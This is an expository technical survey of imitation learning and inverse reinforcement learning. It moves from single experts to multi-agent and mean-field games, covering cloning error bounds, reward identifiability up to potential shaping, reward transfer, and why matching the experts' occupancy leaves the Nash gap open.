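# Copying Experts or Inferring Their Rewards: Learning from Demonstrations in Multi-Agent Settings

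## Demonstrations, rewards and equilibria

Learning from demonstrations is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it, without anyone specifying the expert's goal. Route choice is a standard example. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey used over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh to fit a cost to each road segment, based on features such as road type and number of lanes. They used these costs to recommend routes that included some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic.

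Someone who watches those taxis can learn to drive as the drivers do, which is imitation learning, or work out what the drivers care about, which is inverse reinforcement learning. A good copy is enough while the city stays the same. If a bridge closes, the copied routes may no longer work, but someone who knows how drivers trade time against distance can still predict where they will go. A city also has many drivers, and the best route for each depends on where the others are. This makes both tasks harder and changes what counts as a good copy.

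### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of a single decision-maker is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s (for a taxi, its current junction and destination) and picks an action a (the road to take next). The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from an expert who follows some policy πᴱ.

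A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. For a taxi it might be minus the minutes that the road takes. The value of a policy is the total reward that it earns on average,

V(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1,

where the horizon H is the number of steps. Many papers let the process run for ever instead and multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then plays the part of the horizon: for γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps.

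Much of the theory rests on one more object, the occupancy measure d(s, a), which is the frequency with which a policy visits state s and takes action a there. In the discounted setting,

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

and the value is the average of r(s, a) under d, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same value under every reward function, including one that the learner has never seen. This is why imitation can work at all without the reward.

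### Three ways to learn from a demonstration

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) sorts the methods by whether they fit the expert's policy, occupancy measure or reward function.

Behavioural cloning fits the policy. Its only input is a list of state–action pairs from the demonstrations. The procedure is ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label, and the output is a policy that predicts what the expert would do. Theorists often measure the error as the distance between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the states that the expert visits:

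ε = E[ ‖π(· | s) − πᴱ(· | s)‖₁ ].

States that the expert never visits carry no weight in this average, so a clone with zero error may do anything at all there.

Adversarial imitation fits the expert's occupancy measure. It needs demonstrations and a way to run trial policies, in a simulator or in the world. It alternates between choosing the reward function that puts the expert's score furthest above the current policy's and improving the policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. It stops when no reward function distinguishes the expert from the policy, and returns the policy. *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) explains why this matches occupancy measures. The distance between the expert's occupancy measure and the learner's, summed over the time steps, equals the largest difference in value between them that any reward function bounded between −1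 and 1 can produce.

The procedure also produces a reward function, which need not be the expert's. In the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a classifier D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state–action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner earns reward for pairs that D rates as likely to be the expert's. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that the log-odds of the best such classifier, log D/(1 − D), equal the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the learner's. That ratio changes whenever the learner changes. Once the learner matches the expert perfectly, D is 1/2 on every pair that they visit and carries no information about the expert's aims.

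Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fits a reward function to the demonstrations. It requires an assumption about how the expert chooses, most simply that the expert's policy is optimal, and usually some knowledge of the transition probabilities. It searches for reward functions under which the demonstrated behaviour satisfies the assumption, and returns either one of them or the whole set. The set is never small, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. A planner can then compute a policy from a returned reward function, even for circumstances the expert never met. Researchers use the term IRL loosely. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), for example, applies it to the alternating procedure of adversarial imitation, although the goal there is a policy.

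### Games with a few players

A Markov game extends a Markov decision process from one decision-maker to n players, such as drivers who slow each other down on a shared road network. In each shared state s, all players act at once. Their joint action (a₁, …, aₙ) determines the probabilities of the next state, and each player i receives its own reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) is the value to player i of following policy πᵢ while the others follow π₋ᵢ.

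A player's best policy now depends on what the others do. A best response to the other players' policies π₋ᵢ is a policy πᵢ that maximises Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) with π₋ᵢ held fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. Work on learning from several experts commonly assumes that the demonstrations come from such an equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the equilibria of a game can also differ in value, whereas all optimal policies of a single agent have the same value.

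There are two ways to grade a joint policy π that a learner has taken from experts who follow πᴱ. The value gap compares earnings when nobody deviates:

ValueGap(π) = maxᵢ [ Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

The Nash gap, also called exploitability, is the most that any player could gain by deviating alone from the learned policies:

NashGap(π) = maxᵢ max over πᵢ′ of [ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

If each player randomises independently of the others, the Nash gap is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium. Bergerault and colleagues note that with rewards between −1 and 1, neither gap can exceed 2/(1 − γ). A gap that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) is therefore about as large as possible.

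The two measures can differ widely in rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Experts in equilibrium choose each move with probability 1/3 and earn 0 on average. If the learned policies have both players always play rock, each still earns 0, so the value gap is 0. But either player could win every round by switching to paper, so the Nash gap is 1 per round.

Tang and colleagues give a more practical example of a navigation app that learns to recommend routes from the record of an earlier version. If every driver follows the advice, a value gap of zero means that they all do at least as well as before. But drivers with their own preferences may not follow it, so the designer also has to know how much they could gain by ignoring it.

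With a single agent, the value gap is the only measure needed. The agent's best deviation is to the optimal policy, which earns as much as an optimal expert, so its gain from deviating equals its shortfall from the expert.

### Games with very large populations

With thousands of drivers, a joint action is a list of thousands of choices, and the Markov game becomes unmanageable. A mean-field game is the limit with infinitely many identical players, each of whom responds only to the population distribution ρ, the share of players in each state. The reward becomes r(s, a, ρ) and the transition probability becomes P(s′ | s, a, ρ). For instance, the reward r̃(s, a) − c·ρ(s), where r̃ is an ordinary reward and c is positive, penalises a player for being in a crowded state. The transition depends on ρ when crowding changes where an action leads, as when a traffic jam keeps a car on the same road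 for another step.

No single player can shift ρ. Given a sequence of distributions ρ₀, ρ₁, and so on, a player therefore faces an ordinary one-agent problem with value

V(π, ρ) = E[ Σₙ r(sₙ, aₙ, ρₙ) ],

where n now counts time steps. But the population consists of such players. If all of them follow π, their distribution moves from one step to the next according to

ρₙ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ ρₙ(s) Σₐ πₙ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, ρₙ).

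Call the resulting sequence ρ(π). A policy π is a Nash equilibrium of the mean-field game when

V(π, ρ(π)) = max over π′ of V(π′, ρ(π)).

The condition describes a fixed point: the policy is a best response to the distribution it produces. One can check a candidate policy by computing the distribution that arises when everyone follows it, holding that distribution fixed, and finding how much better a single player could do against it. This amount is the Nash gap. Ramponi and colleagues note that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states, actions and time steps, and r and P vary smoothly enough with ρ.

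The social optimum is generally a different policy from the equilibrium. It maximises V(π, ρ(π)) over π, so the distribution changes with the policy. Suppose that a short road jams easily and a long one never does. In equilibrium, drivers crowd onto the short road until it is no faster than the long one. A planner minimising average travel time would send fewer cars there, because each car on the short road delays the others and its driver does not bear that delay. According to Ramponi and colleagues, the earliest work on imitation in mean-field games implicitly assumed that the observed population was socially optimal, which can bias the inferred reward when each player is actually maximising its own reward.

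### Origins

Before inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), several systems copied experts by learning a direct mapping from states to actions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list examples including Pomerleau's ALVINN of 1989, a neural network for an autonomous land vehicle, and the 1992 work of Sammut and colleagues on learning to fly. Economists were by then estimating preferences from sequences of choices, for example with an algorithm that Rust published in 1987. Kang proves that, under suitable normalisations, the economists' standard model is equivalent to a widely used modern form of IRL.

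In machine learning, IRL goes back to *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derives three algorithms for picking one. Two of them need the expert's full policy, and the third needs only a finite number of recorded trajectories. Because the set of possible rewards is large, Ng and Russell proposed choosing one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

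Abbeel and Ng used highway driving as their motivating example. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify a reward for driving well, with the right weights on following distance, speed, lane and so on. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, so a policy's value is the same weighted sum of the amounts of each feature it accumulates. The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. When the margin falls below a tolerance ε, for any weights of bounded size, including the true ones, some policy on the list earns within ε of the expert.

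They tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm qualitatively reproduced all five. Despite the paper's title, the guarantee covers only behaviour, not the learned reward. For example, one style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars, but the learned reward weights penalised the right lane nearly twice as heavily as the left, although the style includes no preference between them.

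In 2010, Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues first extended IRL to several agents in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They inferred a reward for each of four traffic signals from about 15,000 state–action pairs per signal. A central controller then set all four signals to maximise a weighted sum of the inferred rewards, and it regulated traffic better than the hand-written rules that had served as the expert. Because one controller controlled all the signals, the method did not have to account for equilibria.

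In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) studied games in which all players move once, at the same time. They replaced optimality with regret, the amount a player would gain by switching actions. For every reward that is a weighted sum of known features, their method requires the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed play. It then chooses the most random behaviour that meets this requirement. Freihaut and Ramponi credit Lin and colleagues with the extension to Markov games in 2014, for players with directly opposed interests, and Yu and colleagues with a multi-agent version of maximum-entropy IRL in 2019. Ramponi and colleagues introduced the Nash gap as a measure of imitation only in 2023, for mean-field games. A year later, Tang and colleagues observed that most empirical work on copying several agents still relied on the value gap.

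## One expert acting alone

With a single expert, the value gap depends on how accurately the learner copies, what it copies, and the horizon H.

### What a copying error costs

Suppose that each step pays between 0 and 1, and that a behavioural clone has cloning error ε, as defined earlier, at every step. Now imagine the clone and the expert running side by side, with their random choices aligned as closely as possible. As long as they have agreed so far, they pick different actions at the next step with probability at most ε/2. Until they first disagree, they are in the same state and earn the same reward. Afterwards the clone may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and it may earn nothing for the rest of the episode. The expected loss is therefore at most

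(ε/2) · [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/4,

which is of order H²ε.

In some tasks, doubling the number of steps does nearly quadruple the clone's loss. Suppose a driver on a cliff road receives a reward of 1 for each step on the road and nothing after a fall. A clone with a 0.1% chance of driving off at each step loses, on average, about 5 points out of 100 over 100 steps and about 19 out of 200 over 200 steps.

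Ramponi and colleagues note that adversarial imitation has a bound of order Hε, where ε is the difference between the two occupancy measures at each step. With rewards of at most 1, this difference changes the expected reward at each step by at most ε, and there are H steps. The cloning error is a different quantity because it covers only the states that the expert visits, whereas the occupancy error includes any drift away from them. A clone with error ε can have an occupancy error of order Hε by the end of an episode, which makes the bound H²ε again. Adversarial imitation avoids the extra factor of H by running trial policies and correcting the observed drift.

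### How many demonstrations a long task needs

The bound H²ε takes the error ε as given. Whether long tasks are hard to copy also depends on how quickly the error falls as the number of demonstrations n grows. For years theorists combined the worst case for both and concluded that the number of demonstrations cloning needs grows with H². Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often too pessimistic. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, already common in practice, which selects from a class Π of candidate policies the one that gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability.

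The idea is easiest to see when neither the expert nor any candidate randomises, and Π is a finite list that includes the expert's policy. The method then picks a candidate that agrees with every demonstrated action. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of episodes survives n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So with probability 1 − δ, every surviving candidate has

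p ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n.

When the clone does not depart from the expert during an episode, it earns exactly what the expert earns. If R is the largest total reward in an episode, the value gap is therefore at most R · log(|Π|/δ)/n, which does not include the episode length H. Given a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the clone departs from the expert in fewer than 2% of episodes, with 99% confidence, however long the episodes are.

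Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n, that also holds when candidates randomise. The older argument bounded the chance of a mistake anywhere in an episode by H times the average chance per step, whereas they bound the chance for the whole episode directly.

The gap can still depend on the horizon in two ways. If a task gives a reward of up to 1 at every step, then R = H and the gap grows linearly with the horizon. The size of Π can also depend on H. Using a separate policy for each step makes log |Π| proportional to H, while using one neural network for every step does not. Separate policies therefore restore the factor H², which no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid. Clones did no worse on longer tasks in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where a single network chose every action and rewards were scaled to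 remove the effect of episode length.

The old H² bound had motivated methods that query the expert during training. The best known is DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It runs the learner's policy and asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. Its guarantee depends on μ, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On the cliff road μ is about H, but it is small where a driver can steer back. Foster and colleagues show that querying still helps when each step has its own policy and μ is small. In general, though, when every step carries a reward, no method can bring the gap below order H/n, even with queries and μ = 1.

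Experts who randomise are harder to copy. When every step gives a reward, the bound becomes H · √(log |Π|/n), so reaching a fixed accuracy again takes a number of demonstrations proportional to H². Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general.

Later work has found other conditions that make long tasks hard again, such as when the class Π does not contain the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the error of log-loss cloning can then exceed that of the best policy in Π by a factor proportional to H, even with unlimited data. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a different estimator whose guarantee does not include this factor.

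When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the learner's action almost never equals the expert's exactly, so every episode contains a disagreement and the argument above does not help. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), log-loss cloning cannot imitate a deterministic expert in this setting. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds on the error that hold no matter how long the demonstrations are.

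Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who makes random mistakes. At each step the expert follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and a noise distribution otherwise, and the learner tries to match the good policy. Once the expert averages more than roughly one mistake per episode, the number of demonstrations needed for cloning grows like (1 − η)^−H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With a 5% chance of a mistake at each step, about one demonstration in 170 is free of mistakes over 100 steps, and about one in 28,500 over 200 steps. If the learner can instead query the same noisy expert in the states it reaches itself, on the order of H² rounds are enough. In their test on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with 20% of the expert's actions corrupted, the querying method did far better than cloning.

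### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Inferring the reward is harder than copying in one basic respect, because many rewards fit the expert's policy even when that policy is known perfectly. Constant rewards fit any behaviour. Another reward gives 1 for the action the expert takes in each state and 0 for any other action. A reward of this kind can explain any deterministic expert, but it contains no information that a copy of the policy lacks.

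Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, produces candidates that are less obviously empty. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace r by

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + h(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′. Along any path, the added terms are h(s₀) − γh(s₁), then γh(s₁) − γ²h(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except h(s₀). Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

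An expert who always takes the best action reveals only which action that is. An expert who chooses better actions more often, but not always, also reveals how much better they are. The standard model of such an expert adds a bonus to the reward at each step, equal to λ times the entropy of π(· | s), a measure of how random the choice is. Let V(s) be the most that the expert can earn from state s, including the bonuses, and let

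Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

be the value of taking action a and continuing optimally. The best policy is then

π(a | s) = exp[ (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ ].

Taking logarithms for two actions a and b in the same state and subtracting gives

λ log π(a | s) − λ log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

With λ = 1, for example, an expert who takes action a 73% of the time and action b 27% of the time values a about 1 unit more than b.

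This difference mixes the immediate reward with what comes later. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

An observer who knows the policy, the transitions, γ and λ knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V can be any function, and that each choice of V gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n unknowns, which matches the free choice of V in each state.

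If two rewards fit the same policy with value functions V₁ and V₂, subtracting their equations shows that the rewards differ by a shaping term with h = V₁ − V₂. So the policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping. Kang recounts that Magnac and Thesmar proved this in 2002 for the economists' version of the model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the result still holds with other smooth bonuses in place of entropy, but does not cover experts who simply take the best action.

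### Two rewards for one taxi

Suppose a taxi moves between a station and an airport. From the station, the left road leads to the airport and the right road loops back to the station. From the airport, both roads lead to the station. Let γ = 0.9, and compare two drivers:

| State and action | r: values being at the airport | r̃: likes the left road |
|---|---|---|
| Station, left road | 0 | 0.9 |
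| Station, right road | 0 | 0 |
| Airport, either road | 1 | 0 |

The second reward is a shaped version of the first, with h = 0 at the station and h = −1 at the airport. On the left road, for instance, r̃ = 0 + 0 − 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9.

Both drivers should take the left road. Starting at the station, the first driver then collects rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the second collects 0.9, 0, 0.9, 0 and so on. After discounting, both sequences are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. If the drivers randomise with λ = 1, each takes the left road 64% of the time. An observer can infer from this that the left road is better by log(0.644/0.356), or about 0.59, but cannot tell whether the driver likes the road itself or the place it leads to.

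Now suppose roadworks swap the two roads, so the left road loops back to the station and the right road leads to the airport. The first driver switches to the right road and, when randomising, takes it 64% of the time. The second stays with the left road, which now gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, and takes it 79% of the time when randomising. If the real driver cares about the airport and a planner uses r̃, the taxi circles the station forever and earns 0 instead of 4.74. A deterministic clone of the original driver would make the same mistake.

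The standard argument for inferring rewards is that they carry over to new environments, as in the closed bridge example. Cao and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the policies they face change, so a forecast built on the old rules fails. The taxi example shows that a recovered reward carries over only if the remaining ambiguity makes no difference in the new environment. Shaping terms are part of that ambiguity, and they depend on the transition probabilities, which have changed.

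Economists often reduce the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. In Rust's study of bus engines, this action is replacing the engine, whose cost is known. Kang shows that the remaining rewards then follow from the policy. If the assumed reward is wrong, the result is a shaped version of the true reward and may fail in a new environment.

One can also assume that the reward depends only on the state. This is enough for the taxi, because it rules out r̃, which assigns different rewards to the two roads from the station. The assumption does not help where actions have no effect on the next state. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on this assumption. It trains a classifier much as GAIL does, but splits the classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term. According to Kang, the split is guaranteed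 to be right only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training converges exactly.

A third way is to watch the same expert in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant if the two environments' transition probabilities or discount factors differ in a suitable way. The two road layouts satisfy this condition, so watching the taxi driver before and after the roadworks would determine the driver's reward up to a constant.

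### Which ambiguities matter

Removing the ambiguity is often unnecessary. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. The data are sufficient for a given use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer for that use.

By this test, a randomising expert's policy is sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, because shaping never changes which policies are optimal. But an optimal expert's policy is not sufficient for predicting how often a randomising expert would take suboptimal actions, because it is consistent with a wider set of rewards, including ones that differ in how much worse those actions are. Noise is also informative in other kinds of data. If people compare pairs of trajectories and make more mistakes when the two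 are close in value, the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of the difference. Perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order, which may not be enough to choose well when outcomes are uncertain.

Changing the environment can make a harmless ambiguity in the reward harmful. Skalse and colleagues also allow the reward to depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose a road leads to either of two places with equal probability. A reward of 0 at both is then indistinguishable from a reward of +100 at one and −100 at the other, since both average 0. If the probability of reaching the +100 place rises to 60%, the averages become 0 and +20. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, however slightly, a reward can fit the old data perfectly and have any expected value in the new environment.

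### When a recovered reward transfers

Cao and colleagues' result on two environments assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of what can happen with finite data. The expert's reward r is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. In the first environment actions have no effect, so −r explains the behaviour as well as r does. In the second environment one action has an effect of size β. Any β above zero satisfies the condition for exact identification, but when β is small, −r still explains the behaviour in both environments almost perfectly. A planner who uses −r in a third environment, where actions matter, loses about 4.81, on a scale where earning the reward at every step is worth 10.

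A better measure is how different the two environments are. For each set of transition probabilities P, the possible shaping terms form a flat subspace U(P) of the space of all rewards. Watching experts in two environments leaves only the overlap of their subspaces. Constants always lie in the overlap, so the smallest angle between the subspaces is always zero, and the next one, θ₂, measures how clearly the data separate everything else. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then in any new environment, planning with that reward loses at most

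ε = ε̂ / [ C · sin²(θ₂/2) ],

where C depends on the problem. When θ₂ is small, halving it makes this bound four times worse. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to environments whose subspaces lie at small angles to the original.

They tested the first result in a grid world with two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased θ₂, and the recovered reward then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid with rearranged controls. The constants in the theory are too large to be useful for planning an experiment. For entropy bonuses, 1/C grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) and also grows as the expert becomes more deterministic. These are worst-case bounds, and it is not known whether they are tight.

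Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it watches the expert. This is useful in a robotics laboratory, for example, where changing an object's friction or weight is easy but a skilled operator's time is limited. The method first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss in the worst of these environments is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of how many environments there are. In environments outside the set, some error may remain however much data is collected. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing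 methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how randomly the expert acts.

All of these results depend on a correct model of how the expert chooses, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no simple model of human choice can be entirely right. A second player adds another ambiguity, because the expert's choices then reflect an average over what the other player might do. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) proves that changing the transition probabilities cannot make up for seeing too few of the other player's policies.

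## Copying a few players

A learner can copy several experts in equilibrium exactly in every recorded state and still lose heavily, because an opponent can move the game to a state that was not recorded. This problem does not arise with a single expert, because only its own choices and the fixed transition probabilities determine which states it reaches. An exact copy therefore never leaves the recorded states.

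### A perfect copy that loses

Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, illustrate this with a two-player game that has only three states. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Play starts in state 1, where player 2 alone decides what happens next. One action leads to state 2, where nobody wins anything, and the other leads to state 3. In state 3 both players move at once, and player 1 wins the following amount from player 2:

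| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses top | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 chooses bottom | 0 | −12 |

An expert playing as player 1 chooses top in state 3, which wins 1 point whatever player 2 does. Player 2 would lose 1 point by going to state 3 and nothing by going to state 2, so player 2 always goes to state 2. Both players earn 0, and neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

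The equilibrium depends on what player 1 would do in state 3, which is off-path, meaning that the experts never visit it but a deviation can reach it. If player 1 chose top there with probability q, player 2 could go to state 3, choose right and win 12 − 13q on average. This deviation is unprofitable only if q is at least 12/13.

The recordings contain only states 1 and 2, where a behavioural clone copies both experts without error. It has no data for state 3, so by the usual convention it gives every action there the same probability. Player 2 can then go to state 3, choose right and win 5.5 on average. The cloning error and the value gap are both 0, but the Nash gap is 5.5.

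A cleverer guess would not help, because the same recordings could come from a second game in which the two rows of the table are swapped and bottom is the safe choice. The experts behave identically in states 1 and 2 of both games. If the learner chooses top with probability q, player 2 can win 12 − 13q in the original game and 13q − 1 in the second. The larger of these is smallest at q = 1/2, where both equal 5.5, so for any q player 2 can win at least 5.5 in one of the games. Inferring the payoffs from the recordings would not help here either, since both tables fit them equally well.

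### Where the deviator's gain comes from

Suppose player i switches from the learned policy πᵢ to another policy πᵢ′ while the other players keep their learned policies π₋ᵢ. Tang and colleagues split this deviator's gain, Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π), into a sum of three parts, shown in the rows below. The last column gives the numbers for player 2's visit to state 3.

| Part of the gain | Formula | Example |
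|---|---|---|
| What the deviation earns against the copies, beyond what it would earn against the experts | Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, πᴱ₋ᵢ) | 5.5 − (−1) = 6.5 |
| What the deviation would gain against the experts | Vᵢ(πᵢ′, πᴱ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᴱ) | −1 − 0 = −1 |
| What the copies fall short of the experts when nobody deviates | Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(π) | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Ordinary imitation makes the shortfall small, and when the experts are in equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating against them. But neither fact limits how much more a deviation can earn against the copies than against the experts. That depends on what the experts would have done in the states the deviation leads to, which the recordings may not show.

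Tang and colleagues study a mediator, such as a navigation app, that privately recommends an action to each player. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if no player, knowing only its own recommendation, would gain by disobeying it. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green can infer that the cross traffic sees red, so the driver's best choice is to go. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator randomises independently for each player.

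A mediator's regret is the most any one player could gain by following some rule for disobeying its recommendations. The regret gap is the learned mediator's regret minus the expert mediator's. If the expert's recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, the expert's regret is zero, so the regret gap equals the learned mediator's regret and is the equivalent of the Nash gap for correlated equilibria.

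A zero regret gap is a stronger condition than a zero value gap if it holds for every reward function and every deviation. To prove this, Tang and colleagues use a reward of −1 for one joint action in one state and 0 for everything else. A player can always avoid the penalty by deviating, so the regret under this reward equals the expected number of penalties, which is H times the occupancy of that state and joint action. If the learner and the expert have equal regret under all such rewards, they have equal occupancy measures and therefore equal values. A zero regret gap under a single reward function does not guarantee a zero value gap, because the learner may have reached a different equilibrium with lower value.

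### Matching occupancies leaves the gap open

The converse is false. Tang and colleagues construct a game of H steps in which the learner matches the experts' occupancy measure exactly but the regret gap is H − 2, so the gap can grow linearly with H, the worst possible rate.

Two players share the same reward and have three actions each, a₁, a₂ and a₃. In the first state, both experts choose a₁, which leads to a path with no reward. The players can leave that path only if player 1 chooses a₂ while player 2 chooses a₁, which takes them to a side state. If they repeat that pair of actions there, they reach a path with a reward of 1 at every step. Any other pair returns them to the path with no reward.

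The experts would both choose a₃ in the side state. Neither player can turn that into the winning pair alone, so neither gains by deviating and the experts are in equilibrium. The learner copies the experts everywhere on the recorded path, but has both players choose a₁ in the side state. Player 1 can now choose a₂ twice in a row and collect H − 2 points, or 98 in a game of 100 steps. This deviation helps both players because they share the reward, but it still counts towards regret, which measures the incentive to abandon the recommended play whether or not doing so harms anyone.

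Adversarial imitation has the same weakness as cloning. Tang and colleagues study a joint version, which treats the players as one agent choosing joint actions. In the example, the learner's occupancy measure already equals the experts', so no reward function can distinguish the two and the procedure stops. By running trial policies, the learner can see which states its own policy reaches, but not what the experts would have done in the side state. The single-agent bounds on the value gap apply unchanged to joint cloning and joint adversarial imitation.

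In this example, a learner that knows the transition probabilities can work out that a₃ is the only choice in the side state that returns play to states in the recordings whatever a single deviator does. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-player zero-sum game in which this knowledge is not enough. In one off-path state, each pair of actions leads to a different next state. Some of those next states let player 1 exploit player 2, others let player 2 exploit player 1, and none of them appear in the recordings, so knowing where each pair leads does not tell the learner which action to choose. For every method that uses only fixed recordings, there is a game of this kind in which the Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), even if the method knows all the transition probabilities and has unlimited data.

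### How far deviations stray from the data

These examples are extreme because the recordings contain nothing at all about some important state. In practice a state may appear in the data, but rarely. The concentrability coefficient measures how serious this is. Let d(s) be the frequency with which the recordings visit state s, and let d′(s) be the frequency with which play visits it when one player deviates and the others act as the experts do. Then

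C = maxₛ d′(s)/d(s).

Suppose a deviation always leads to state 3. If a quarter of the recordings pass through that state, C is 4, and if none do, C is infinite.

Whether the coefficient is finite for the three-state game depends on which deviations it covers. Player 2's best response is to go to state 2 against the real experts but to state 3 against the clone. Counting only best responses to the experts gives a finite coefficient. The coefficient C_max covers the best responses to every policy a learner might produce, and it is infinite for this game.

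*Learning Equilibria from Data* (May 2025) suggested that cloning should work well when the experts' best responses stay on the recorded path, but left open whether a finite coefficient for the experts is enough for some method. In a paper that October, Freihaut and colleagues used the three-state game to show that it is not. They prove that for any method applied to fixed recordings, there is a game with a finite coefficient for the experts and an infinite C_max in which the method has a Nash gap of at least (H − 1)/60. They call a visit to state 3 an irrational deviation because the real experts would punish it, but it is irrational only if the other players know how to punish it.

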